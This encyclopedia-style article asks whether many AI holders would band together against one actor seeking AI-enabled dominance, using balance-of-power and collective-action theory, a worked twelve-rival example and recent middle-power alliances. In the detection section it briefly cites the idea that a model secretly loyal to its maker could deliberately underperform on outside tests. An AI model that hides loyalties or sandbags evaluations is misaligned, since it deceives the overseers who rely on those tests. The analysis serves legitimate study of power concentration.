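# Collective Action Among Many AI Holders Against an Aspiring Dominant Actor

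## The claim that many AI holders would check one

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that can write software, plan a political campaign or design a weapon gives power to whoever directs it. Since at least the mid-2010s, people who study such systems have worried that one state, company or small group could get far enough ahead to rule everyone else. A common reply is that many states, firms and ordinary citizens will have capable AI, and that if one of them tries to take control, the rest will stop it.

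Historians and political scientists have argued for generations about when states band together against a rising power and when they leave the job to someone else. The same question applies to AI holders, who include companies and private citizens as well as states, and who may have less time to act.

An *AI holder* is any state, firm, group or person with access to a capable AI system that follows its instructions. An *aspiring dominant actor* is a state, company or small group that tries to gain lasting control over the others. "The leader" is an aspiring dominant actor that also has the most capable AI. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will "despite resistance", and *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows from that definition. By Weber's definition, an actor that the others can stop does not dominate them, however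 good its AI is.

### The argument at its strongest

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the fullest recent version of this claim in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He wants as many people as possible to have superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, with every agent serving its own user's goals, so that the agents "check and compete with each other". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits, but that justice would be fairer than it is today if everyone had one. Similarly, he argues that one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but that every system would be hardened if everyone had that skill. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralisation worries him more than any of the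 specific risks others talk about.

OpenAI started in 2015 with much the same idea. Sam Altman, then its co-chair, told the journalist Steven Levy that people collectively restrain humanity's bad elements, and that he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and disagreed with Altman's argument.

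One can build a stronger case than either executive made. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. The rest of the world would therefore out-earn a state seeking dominance by at least three to one, and a company by more than ninety-nine to one. Almost everyone stands to lose from domination, including most people who are powerful now. Leads in AI are also short, since Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy innovations within months, making even a two-month advantage valuable. And because each holder's AI obeys its holder, the leader cannot simply order the others' systems to stand down.

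The other AI holders might not have to fight. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar suggest that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they had a clear opportunity. If so, expecting resistance could keep most of them from trying.

This argument assumes that AI does what its holder tells it. The newsletter Platformer called that the most worrisome element of Zuckerberg's essay, because he treats safety as a matter of who holds power even though the question of whether anyone can control the systems is no longer theoretical. The objection is serious, but it concerns a different danger. Even if the systems always obey, the argument still depends on the holders using them against the aspirant.

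### Who would resist, and with what

States have the widest choice of means. They can use force, impose sanctions, seize data centres, withhold export licences or change the law.

AI developers, the companies that train the models, control supply. They can cut off a customer, release a competing model or inspect a rival's system for hidden loyalty to its maker. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that developers could also use this control against weaker states, denying them data, computing capacity or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. It also cites the falling-out between the developer Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 as evidence that AI firms and the US government have not yet found a predictable balance.

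Other firms sell what the leader needs, such as chips, electricity and credit, and buy what it makes. They can refuse to supply, sue, or take their custom elsewhere. Citizens can vote, strike, boycott and march, and mass refusal of this kind has undone rulers who had all the guns. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson recalls a military coup in Ghana whose leaders ended up handing power back because dissatisfaction had spread so widely through society. (He adds that a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refuse.)

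These means differ in how many participants they need and how quickly they work. The only maker of an essential chip component can hurt the leader without help, but a strike or customer boycott needs many people to have any effect. An army can move within hours, a lawsuit may take years, and an election must wait for its scheduled date.

### A leader and twelve others

In a hypothetical case, one company, the leader, runs the *frontier system*, the most capable AI of its time, on 40% of the world's computing capacity for AI. Twelve other holders have 5% each: three states, three rival AI developers, four other firms and two citizens' organisations through which millions of people pool their personal agents. (The equal shares are unrealistic but keep the arithmetic simple.) The twelve holders' *lagging systems* are about six months behind. One of the four firms makes a component that the leader's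 chips require. Seven of the twelve rent part of their AI from the leader.

In January the leader stops selling its newest system and keeps it in-house. By March it is offering governments cheap policing and defence software if they use no other supplier. One of the three states, the leader's home government, opens a case to break the company up. The leader demands that the government drop the case and give it a veto over AI law, and it tells its customers that services they depend on might become unreliable. It expects its capacity to grow by half over the coming year while everyone else's stays the same.

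If capacity simply adds up, the twelve outweigh the leader by 60 to 40. Nine of them would still outweigh it, by 45 to 40, but if four stay out, the remaining eight only tie with it. The leader also ties, at 50 each, if just two holders change sides, since each one takes 5 from the coalition and adds 5 to the leader. If nobody does anything for a year, the leader reaches 60 by growth alone.

### Two ways for resistance to fail

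A *collective action problem* arises when the members of a group would all be better off if they contributed to a common aim, but each would do even better by leaving the contributions to others. Suppose that each of the twelve would lose 100 units if the leader became dominant, and that a member who joins the resistance loses 10 units through lost contracts and retaliation. If all twelve join and win, they lose 120 units in total and avoid losing 1,200.

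Suppose one holder, deciding alone, could raise the chance of stopping the leader by five percentage points if it joined. That increase is worth 60 to the twelve together (5% of 1,200) but only 5 to the holder, which would give up 10 by joining. So it stays out. If the other eleven reason the same way, nobody resists the leader, even though all twelve wanted some resistance.

The result depends heavily on what each holder expects the others to do. If a holder believes that exactly eight others have joined and that a ninth would decide the outcome, joining brings it a gain of 100 for a loss of 10, so it now resists even though its interests have not changed.

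Resistance can also fail because the other actors are too weak, even if they all join. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes him as saying that an actor has one when its lead, in technology and otherwise, would let it achieve "complete world domination". Such an actor could impose its will on all others and keep doing so. The leader in the invented case does not have this advantage in January. It may have it a year later, in which case a coalition that spent the year bargaining over who should bear the burden would have missed its chance to stop the leader.

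An actor with a lead won't necessarily exploit it. Alexander pointed out that the United States mostly failed to exploit its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

### The four links

To stop the leader, the twelve must see the threat in time, have enough capability between them, each be willing to make the sacrifices required, and be able to act together. Even if each condition has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting all four is only about 41%.

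Other AI holders may not notice the threat in time to check it. Alexander thought that a government which noticed someone a quarter as powerful as itself would probably act, so an upstart could win only by moving too fast for anyone to notice or respond. But a developer can run its best models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought adds that a model loyal to its maker could deliberately underperform when outsiders test it. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that people may find it hard to tell normal corruption from a permanent shift of power, and that war or unemployment may distract them. How likely the other holders are to notice in time depends on how fast the leader grows and whether they learn about the world through AI that the leader supplies.

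The most serious difficulty for the argument from combined capability comes from Zuckerberg himself, who writes that a self-improving AI system might in theory get at least a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt of power. If a holder with 1% of the world's computing capacity made that hundredfold gain while the others gained nothing, it would have the equivalent of 100 units against their 99. Under that assumption, holding a majority of the world's hardware would not protect the others. Whether the assumption is fair depends on how quickly others copy the gain, how well many lagging systems can do the work of one frontier system, and the *offence-defence balance*, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to defend against it.

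Holders' willingness to act together depends on the collective action problem, the size of the group, and any rewards or penalties that reach only those who contribute or only those who don't. The leader can try to reduce that willingness by offering a *side payment*, which is a benefit for leaving the coalition or staying out of it, or a share of the winnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a coalition of democracies make an offer of the second kind, spreading the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. A less friendly leader could make the same offer. Hadshar expects that returns to capital could leave many of today's elites richer under concentrated power, and less inclined to resist it.

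Joint action can fail even when every holder is willing to take part. On AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a coup by a tenth of an army. If the other soldiers support the old government but don't know that their comrades do too, each may accept the new rulers as a done deal. They lack *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. AI might help by negotiating among many parties at once, verifying that they keep their word, and supporting *conditional commitments*, which are binding promises to act if, and only if, specified others also act. It might equally help the leader stop the others from coordinating.

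Where defence takes few enough resources, each holder can protect itself for selfish reasons, without relying on others' willingness or on joint action. In Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example, a firm can patch its own servers without allies. His courtroom example has one litigant facing another, so it doesn't involve a coalition either. Economic sanctions on the leader, or a joint refusal to sell it chips, would require holders to act together. In *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, the trade publication PPC Land noted a further gap: the essay compares a world where one party has superintelligence with a world where everyone does, but leaves out the case in between, where access is broad but unequal, as it is for the leader and its twelve rivals.

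### Who doubts the safeguard and who relies on it

Researchers at Forethought accept much of the argument. If everyone had access to the capabilities that help someone seize power, they write, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. But they doubt that access will stay so wide. Rising costs may leave only a few frontier projects, automated research may put the leading one far ahead, and a government may merge the rest in the name of security. Inside each project, a few executives or officials may keep the strongest systems for themselves. Strikes and civil disobedience could then fail because the ruler would no longer need the people taking part. The researchers' remedies include spreading access by sharing most capabilities widely and dangerous ones with several monitored parties, and avoiding a single national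 AI project unless other risks demand it.

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes a failure in which hardly anyone tries to resist. In its fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029 and wins three of the nine seats on a government council that directs all US AI development. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main rival, economic models generated by the council predict collapse and China overtaking the US, and the proposal fails. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the merger, and the advisers, mostly older models from the same two companies, tell them that it serves the national interest. Hadshar also presents the counterargument that automated research may not produce a runaway lead, and that people with power today will try very hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on.

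On the other side, Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier. Zuckerberg has relied on dispersion for longer, though he has changed his account of who would check whom. In an earlier version, reported by Time, governments and institutions with more computing power would use their AI to police bad actors with less. This would defend against smaller bad actors but not against the largest actor. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent".

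It is also unclear what would keep AI dispersed. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 65% of experts said that a major open-source release of a frontier model, or a coalition of poorer countries to share computing capacity, would spread frontier capabilities. But 43% thought a binding international treaty would concentrate them, so a treaty meant to hold a coalition of AI holders together might undermine the dispersal it depends on.

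Zuckerberg's 2026 essay also relies on collective action. To keep a self-improving system from outweighing everyone else, he wants Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity between them that most of it can go on serving individual people. If such a system shows signs of harmful behaviour, the labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately". But he also describes these labs as competing for two-month leads in what is likely the most competitive industry in history.

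## Balancing, buck-passing and bandwagoning among states

A state that sees another becoming strong enough to dominate it can *balance*, which means trying to check the rising power by building up its own strength or by allying with others. It can *pass the buck*, leaving other states to do the balancing. Or it can *bandwagon*, joining the rising power for safety or a share of the gains. Anyone who expects many AI holders to check one that seeks dominance is assuming that most of them will balance.

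### When a state should balance

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the standard statement of balance-of-power theory, Kenneth Waltz predicted that states would balance. He assumed that no authority stands above states and that a state's primary aim is to survive, as John Mearsheimer summarises in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009). Such a state has most to fear from whoever is strongest, so Waltz argued that it will join the weaker of two coalitions if it is free to choose, because its partners there need it more and threaten it less. Joining the weaker coalition makes a state safer only if that coalition can gather enough strength to deter an attacker.

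Waltz expected bandwagoning in contests where losing is not dangerous. Politicians who want their party's nomination compete until one pulls ahead, and then most of them support the likely winner, who may have jobs to give. A software company deciding whether to resist a dominant AI provider may be in much the same position. If it expects to survive as a customer or a subsidiary, Waltz's reason for balancing doesn't apply.

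In the 1980s Stephen Walt revised the theory, arguing that states respond more to threat than to power alone. *Balance of threat*, an encyclopaedia article on his work, lists four things that make a state threatening: its overall power, its proximity, its means of attack and how hostile its intentions seem. This helps explain why the countries that allied against Germany in the two world wars had far more combined power than Germany did. If states simply joined the weaker side, some of those countries should have sided with Germany. Walt thought very weak states were more likely to bandwagon, since they add little to a coalition and suffer first if the stronger side retaliates.

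European powers made opposite mistakes before the two world wars. In 1914 allies followed one another into war almost automatically. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Hitler. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder's *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (1990) attributes the difference to leaders' beliefs about military technology. In 1914 they thought attackers would win quickly, so no state could risk losing an ally. By the 1930s, remembering the trenches, they thought defenders could hold out for a long time, so each felt able to wait. If that is right, a widespread belief that AI favours the defender would make AI holders less willing to help each other.

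Mearsheimer added in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state bordering the aggressor has little chance of passing the buck, while a state separated from the aggressor by another great power is tempted to try. The temptation weakens once the aggressor is too strong for any one opponent to contain.

In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Randall Schweller (1994) objected that Walt had looked only at how states respond to threats. Many states that bandwagon are not under threat. They join the stronger side because they want something, as Italy did when it attacked France in June 1940, when the French army was already close to defeat. Balancing requires sacrifices, which states make to keep what they have, whereas bandwagoning for profit often requires few. On Schweller's account, a state's choice depends on whether it is content with its position as well as on how threatened it feels.

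The leader's twelve rivals in the earlier example would be in different positions. The home government, which the leader threatens directly, has good reason to balance. The rival developers may expect the government's court case to stop the leader without their help. A state that the leader has offered cheap policing software has Schweller's reason to join the leader, and Walt's as well if the state is very weak.

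### What the historical tests found

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, pointed out that scholars had developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe and then looked for confirmation mostly there. Waltz had made the much broader claim that "hegemony leads to balance" (hegemony is the dominance of one state over the rest), and that it had done so through all the centuries we can contemplate.

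To test this, the editors brought together political scientists and historians for eight case studies outside the modern European system. These covered the ancient Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The contributors examined whether states usually balanced against a threat of domination, and whether power was therefore usually spread among several states. The rival hypothesis was that one state normally comes to dominate. The editors also checked the pattern against a larger dataset covering most of known international history.

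The companion article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), reported no general tendency towards balance across the eight cases, which span more than 2,000 years. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin all overcame rivals who had reason to unite. Threatened states often tried to resist, but they left too much of the effort to each other or could not reform fast enough. Other obstacles often stopped conquerors, such as the difficulty of governing what they had taken or the entry of new states from outside the region. Both checks could be weaker in future, because a ruler with capable AI may need far fewer officials to govern conquered territory, and there are no undiscovered states left to join the system.

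The eight cases aren't a random sample, and systems with a famous empire are easier to study. But Waltz's claim was about all systems, so even a few clear failures count heavily against it.

Jack Levy and William Thompson tested the theory on the alliances of the European great powers since 1495, distinguishing the leading land power, identified by the size of its army, from the leading naval power. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they reported that great powers had often allied against the leading land power, but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval strength became more concentrated in one state, alliances against that state became rarer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it. They argue that a land power with a huge army can invade and take territory, whereas sea powers such as the Dutch Republic and Britain mostly wanted access to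 markets and had armies too small to conquer other great powers.

Defenders of the theory have several replies. In 2000, Waltz maintained that a disrupted balance would eventually return but that the theory could not predict when. Levy and Thompson argue that the theory applies only to continental systems like Europe's, so the lack of an alliance against the United States after the Cold War is not a puzzle. Others have said that states were in fact balancing against the United States, but "softly", through diplomacy and institutions instead of military alliances. According to Kaufman and colleagues, critics answered that soft balancing was just ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. Mearsheimer, who shares much of Waltz's outlook, concedes the most. He thinks that because Waltz allowed that states often behave foolishly, the theory is better at explaining how the world should work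 than how it has worked.

Waltz's reply may defend the theory, but it should not reassure AI holders much, because a balance that returns after fifty years comes too late if the leader can make its control permanent in two. Levy and Thompson's result is more useful because it suggests asking what kind of power an AI leader would be.

### What middle powers have done so far

No state has yet used AI to try to dominate all the others. But the United States and China are best placed to try, so how other governments treat them now is some evidence of what those governments would do later. Most of the evidence concerns *middle powers*, states with real economic or technical strength that cannot match either country in AI on their own. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies to them: specialising in one part of the AI supply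 chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries.

Many states have aligned with the United States, at least in part. It leads Pax Silica, an arrangement to secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing capacity and models. By September 2026 the arrangement had 24 signatories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined in June after France had at first opposed the idea. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The letter's immediate target was China's AI cooperation organisation, founded in July with 29 members, but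 Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a project middle powers build for themselves.

Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as aligning with the United States from a position of strength, as the first international partner in the US data-centre project Stargate. This resembles what Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit, in which states join the stronger side because they expect to gain from it.

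Some writers on AI strategy call the extreme form of alignment the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power that cannot win the AI race or stop it allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But the superpower keeps or breaks its word when it no longer needs the ally, and by Waltz's reasoning the ally has helped to bring that moment closer.

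Even so, each state may find the bet attractive. Suppose a group of middle powers expect a superpower to win with a probability of 60%, and one state's choice hardly changes this. If the superpower wins, a state that allied with it keeps its independence half the time, and a state that stayed out keeps it a fifth of the time. If the superpower doesn't win, every state stays independent. Allying then gives a state a 70% chance of independence and staying out gives it 52%, so it allies. But if the whole group stayed out and this cut the superpower's chance of winning to 20%, each member would have an 84% chance of independence. These numbers are invented, but they show that the bet is a collective action problem.

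Hedging is at least as common. Kazakhstan both joined the Chinese organisation and signed Pax Silica. Liu (2026) describes the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as following a policy of non-alignment in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, thinks they are right, because being seen as exclusively on one side would be dangerous for the region. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April 2026 that the country would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, but that nobody should see this as weakening its "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

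Several governments have also begun to pool resources. Canada has an explicit policy of forming coalitions issue by issue, so that countries are not, in Prime Minister Mark Carney's words, "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud-computing companies). Canada renewed an agreement with Britain on 13 October 2026, and the Canadian industry ministry announced the renewal in *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

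On 30 October Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future". Their *Joint Statement* (2026) promises joint work on the technologies behind AI, from "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure" to models and software. Canada has joined the EU's supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). But Scott (2026) found in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* that only three of the announced technology measures had got beyond the proposal stage: the supercomputing access, a digital trade agreement and a pact between competition authorities.

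The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) of 2 December is closer to true balancing, because its members want to build their own frontier models. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founders, with the European Commission. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment in one laboratory. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 with over €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years.

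These sums are small compared with what American companies invest. Brookings expects five of them to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. At that rate, they would spend EFAI's billion euros in less than a day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) compares the C$2 billion that Canada's government committed to computing capacity with the C$13 billion that Meta plans to invest in a single data centre in Alberta.

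Brookings describes EU members competing over where to put the computers, whose national champion should lead and who should pay. This looks much like buck-passing, even though the states have already agreed on the aim.

Middle powers could also use their position in the supply chain. Brookings points out that the American AI industry depends on chipmaking machines, memory chips and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but advises against using this as pressure because the confrontation would hurt both sides. Liu is more willing to call it leverage, and thinks that small groups of states with complementary strengths could deter a superpower from coercing them. But in her own example of such pressure, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and the Koreans developed their own suppliers. A coalition that threatens a cut-off too early may likewise prompt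 the leader to develop alternatives.

Some advisers doubt that middle powers should compete at the frontier. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that the race these countries can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies. This may well be the best way for them to get richer from AI, but it leaves others to balance against an aspiring dominant actor.

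Not all joint work is aimed at the strongest side. Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call on AI safety on 9 November, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop common methods for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results. This could help others notice a dangerous lead, but it doesn't commit anyone to act against a company or state that has one.

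So far, middle powers have mostly hedged. They are trying to secure a second supplier, and very little of what they have agreed to would limit what Washington or Beijing can do. This could be a sign that they would fail to balance later. On a more charitable reading, based on Walt's theory, they haven't done more because most of them don't yet see either superpower as a threat to their survival.

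### Whether the leader can reassure the others

If states balance against threats, a leading state might avoid opposition by seeming less threatening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could do this if it were about to get powerful AI well before anyone else. They worry about preventive war, the most violent form of balancing, in which a rival attacks early because it fears losing its independence later. They use *restraint* to mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy.

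A promise alone would not convince anyone, because an aggressive government would make the same one. Patell and Guest therefore consider costly signals, which give information about a state's intentions or change its incentives. One kind, tying hands, means that a state would suffer for breaking a commitment later, for example by losing its reputation because it made the commitment publicly. They also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to attack others' sovereignty.

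Costly signals have two problems here. Patell and Guest call the first the *power shift* problem. If dominance were worth 1,000 units to an aggressive government and breaking a promise lost it 50 in reputation, it would make the promise and break it once it was strong enough. The usual penalties may also disappear, since voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states can punish a cheat only if they still have the means. The second problem, *type shift*, is that today's leaders may be sincere but lose the next election, or change their minds when overwhelming power comes within reach.

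Restraint looks more feasible when the rival is uncertain. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50% chance that, if it is, the United States is on course to get one, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The overall risk is 10%. If signals of restraint reduce the 40% figure to 10%, the overall risk falls to 2.5%, which may be low enough for the rival to decide against war. The reassurance need not be permanent if the rival expects to catch up.

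Patell and Guest's practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and changing how government chooses the people who direct those models. It is unclear whether a foreign government could verify such measures, and their more powerful ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

An aspiring dominant actor gains from looking restrained, because its position improves every month that the other AI holders don't form a coalition against it. They should therefore give its declarations much less weight than steps that reduce what it can do, such as handing part of its computing capacity to parties it doesn't control.

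### Land power or sea power

In 2026 an AI leader looks more like a sea power than a land power. It makes money by selling access, does best when other countries are open to trade, and has no army on anyone's border. More governments have joined American arrangements than have organised against them, much as Levy and Thompson's results would suggest. If the comparison holds, it weakens the case that other states will automatically check a leader, because historically a growing lead at sea attracted allies.

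The comparison is weakest on distance. Defense Priorities' *The balance of power* explains that states are less able to project power over longer distances, which affects how threatening others find them. AI that works through networks loses very little strength over distance. A cyberattack can come from another continent, and in June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for users everywhere. A leading AI holder able to disable other countries' defences or direct their governments would be as dangerous to them as a neighbouring land power, and it might not have to mobilise anything they could see.

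An AI leader could therefore behave like a sea power for years and then quite suddenly become something like a land power. In the example of the twelve, the leading company sells cheap software to governments in March and soon afterwards demands a veto over AI law. The others would then have much the same reason to unite as Europe had against Napoleon, but seven of them would still be renting part of their AI from the leader.

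## Free-riding, group size and who pays for resistance

Buck-passing among states is one form of *free-riding*, which means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. Companies and citizens can free-ride too, because an AI holder that stays out of a successful struggle is as free afterward as one that joined it.

### Olson's argument

Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* attacked the assumption, once taken for granted by economists, that people with a common interest would act on it. He later summarised the book in a dictionary article, *collective action* (2008). Suppose farmers would all gain from a tariff on imports. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide whether it passes, so a farmer who cares only about his own income doesn't pay.

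Group size affects how much of the benefit goes to the member who acts. Suppose that resisting an AI leader costs 20 and is worth 100 to a group, and that any one member could do it alone. With four equal members, each gains 25, so one member would benefit even after bearing the whole cost. With ten equal members, each gains 10, so none will act, even though the group would be 80 better off. But if one of the ten holds 30% of the stake, that member gains 30 and bears the cost of 20, while the other nine free-ride.

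Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough to make paying the whole cost alone worthwhile. A *latent* group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to the others. Consumers, his standard example, have a common interest in opposing laws that raise prices, but no major country has an organisation that most of them belong to. Producers are fewer and each has more at stake, so they organise more easily. An AI leader would have the same advantage over its users. If it overcharged a billion people by $10 a year, it would gain $10 billion, but no user would lose enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

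Even privileged groups resist too little. Suppose a second round of resistance would cost another 20 and be worth another 60 to the group. The member with 30% of the stake would gain only 18, which is less than the cost, so that member stops after the first round.

Large groups that do organise usually rely on *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and farm organisations have deducted dues from the rebates that farmers' cooperatives pay. A coalition against an AI leader could reserve shared computing capacity or legal help for its members.

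But somebody has to set up the coalition first. According to the anonymous study notes archived as Wikisum, the political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that selective incentives explain how a group survives but not how it begins. A union, for example, can't enforce a closed shop before it exists. The leader doesn't have this problem because it already has products to offer or withhold. Olson also thought that established groups generally have better access to selective incentives than new ones, and that groups able to organise usually take quite some time to do so.

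### What NATO's budgets showed

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser applied the argument to states. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, facing a common enemy. If Big Atlantis buys more defence for its own sake than Little Atlantis would ever have bought, Little Atlantis has no reason to buy any. In a more realistic version, Little Atlantis still buys some, because free protection leaves it with more money and it spends part of that on defence. Even so, the larger ally bears a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

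They tested this on the 14 NATO members that had armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match, and was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The sample has only fourteen countries, and two of them strongly affect the result. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest spending share, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The correlation is about 0.73 without Portugal but only about 0.36 without the United States, which is too weak to rule out chance. The test therefore supports the claim that one very large member will overpay, but it provides much weaker evidence about how the other members divide the remaining cost.

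Portugal's case shows how private benefits reduce free-riding. Its army served national aims and also added to NATO's strength. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded, oddly, that an alliance whose members distrust each other may have larger forces, because each member also arms against the others. Rival AI developers similarly build better models to make money, and the capacity they build could also help to check the leader.

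Free-riding may also decrease in an emergency. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more and more help. AI holders who believed they were about to lose their independence might do the same, although by then they might have little time left to act.

*A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing* (Boyer, 1990) listed the model's four assumptions: defence is a pure public good, allies decide without consulting each other, the alliance produces only one such good, and all members produce it equally efficiently. Economists had paid much more attention to the first than to the others. Later work on NATO treated military spending as providing several benefits at once, some of them mainly to the country that pays. On that view, a change in weapons or strategy can change who carries the burden.

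Olson and Zeckhauser thought the large ally could not credibly threaten to abandon members that don't contribute, because a member that falls to the enemy makes the enemy stronger. The twelve AI holders in the earlier example would face the same difficulty, since any member they abandoned could add to the leader's capacity.

### When one volunteer is enough

In the group of four, any member would gain by acting alone, but each would prefer that another member did it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*. Each of *n* players decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. Each player who acts loses *c*, and if at least one acts, everyone receives a benefit *b*.

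The game has equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers, but the players may have no way of agreeing on who. If they all behave alike, each must volunteer with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between volunteering and waiting. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) sets out the calculation. A volunteer gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who waits gets *b*, unless all the others wait too. The two options are equally good when the chance that all *n* − 1 others wait is *c*/*b*. Each player therefore waits with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

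If the cost of acting is a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 4% with two players and about 17% with ten. For the group of four above, where each member would bear a cost of 20 for a benefit of 25, the formula gives a 74% chance that nobody acts. The group of ten with one large stakeholder should do better, because everyone knows which member has to act.

In experiments, people volunteer more than the formula predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10 and volunteering cost €5 or €8. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer when the cost was €5 and 41% when it was €8. Every larger group had a volunteer, although the formula gives the largest groups about an 80% chance of having none when the cost is €8. There were only two groups of 39 and two of about 100. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's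 Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) likewise found that each person volunteered less often in a larger group, but that larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often.

One explanation is that some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) describe an experiment where a volunteer gave up $1 or $4 to compensate an unlucky member of the group. They estimated that 15% to 36% of participants were of this type, with the lowest share when helping was expensive and anonymous. They concluded that such people are enough to overcome free-riding unless the task needs widespread participation.

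This is encouraging for tasks that one AI holder can do alone, such as publishing evidence that the leader's model has a hidden loyalty. But the participants risked only a few euros or dollars. A firm that defies its main AI supplier may risk its whole business, and its board answers to shareholders who might prefer to let a competitor take that risk.

### How the contributions combine

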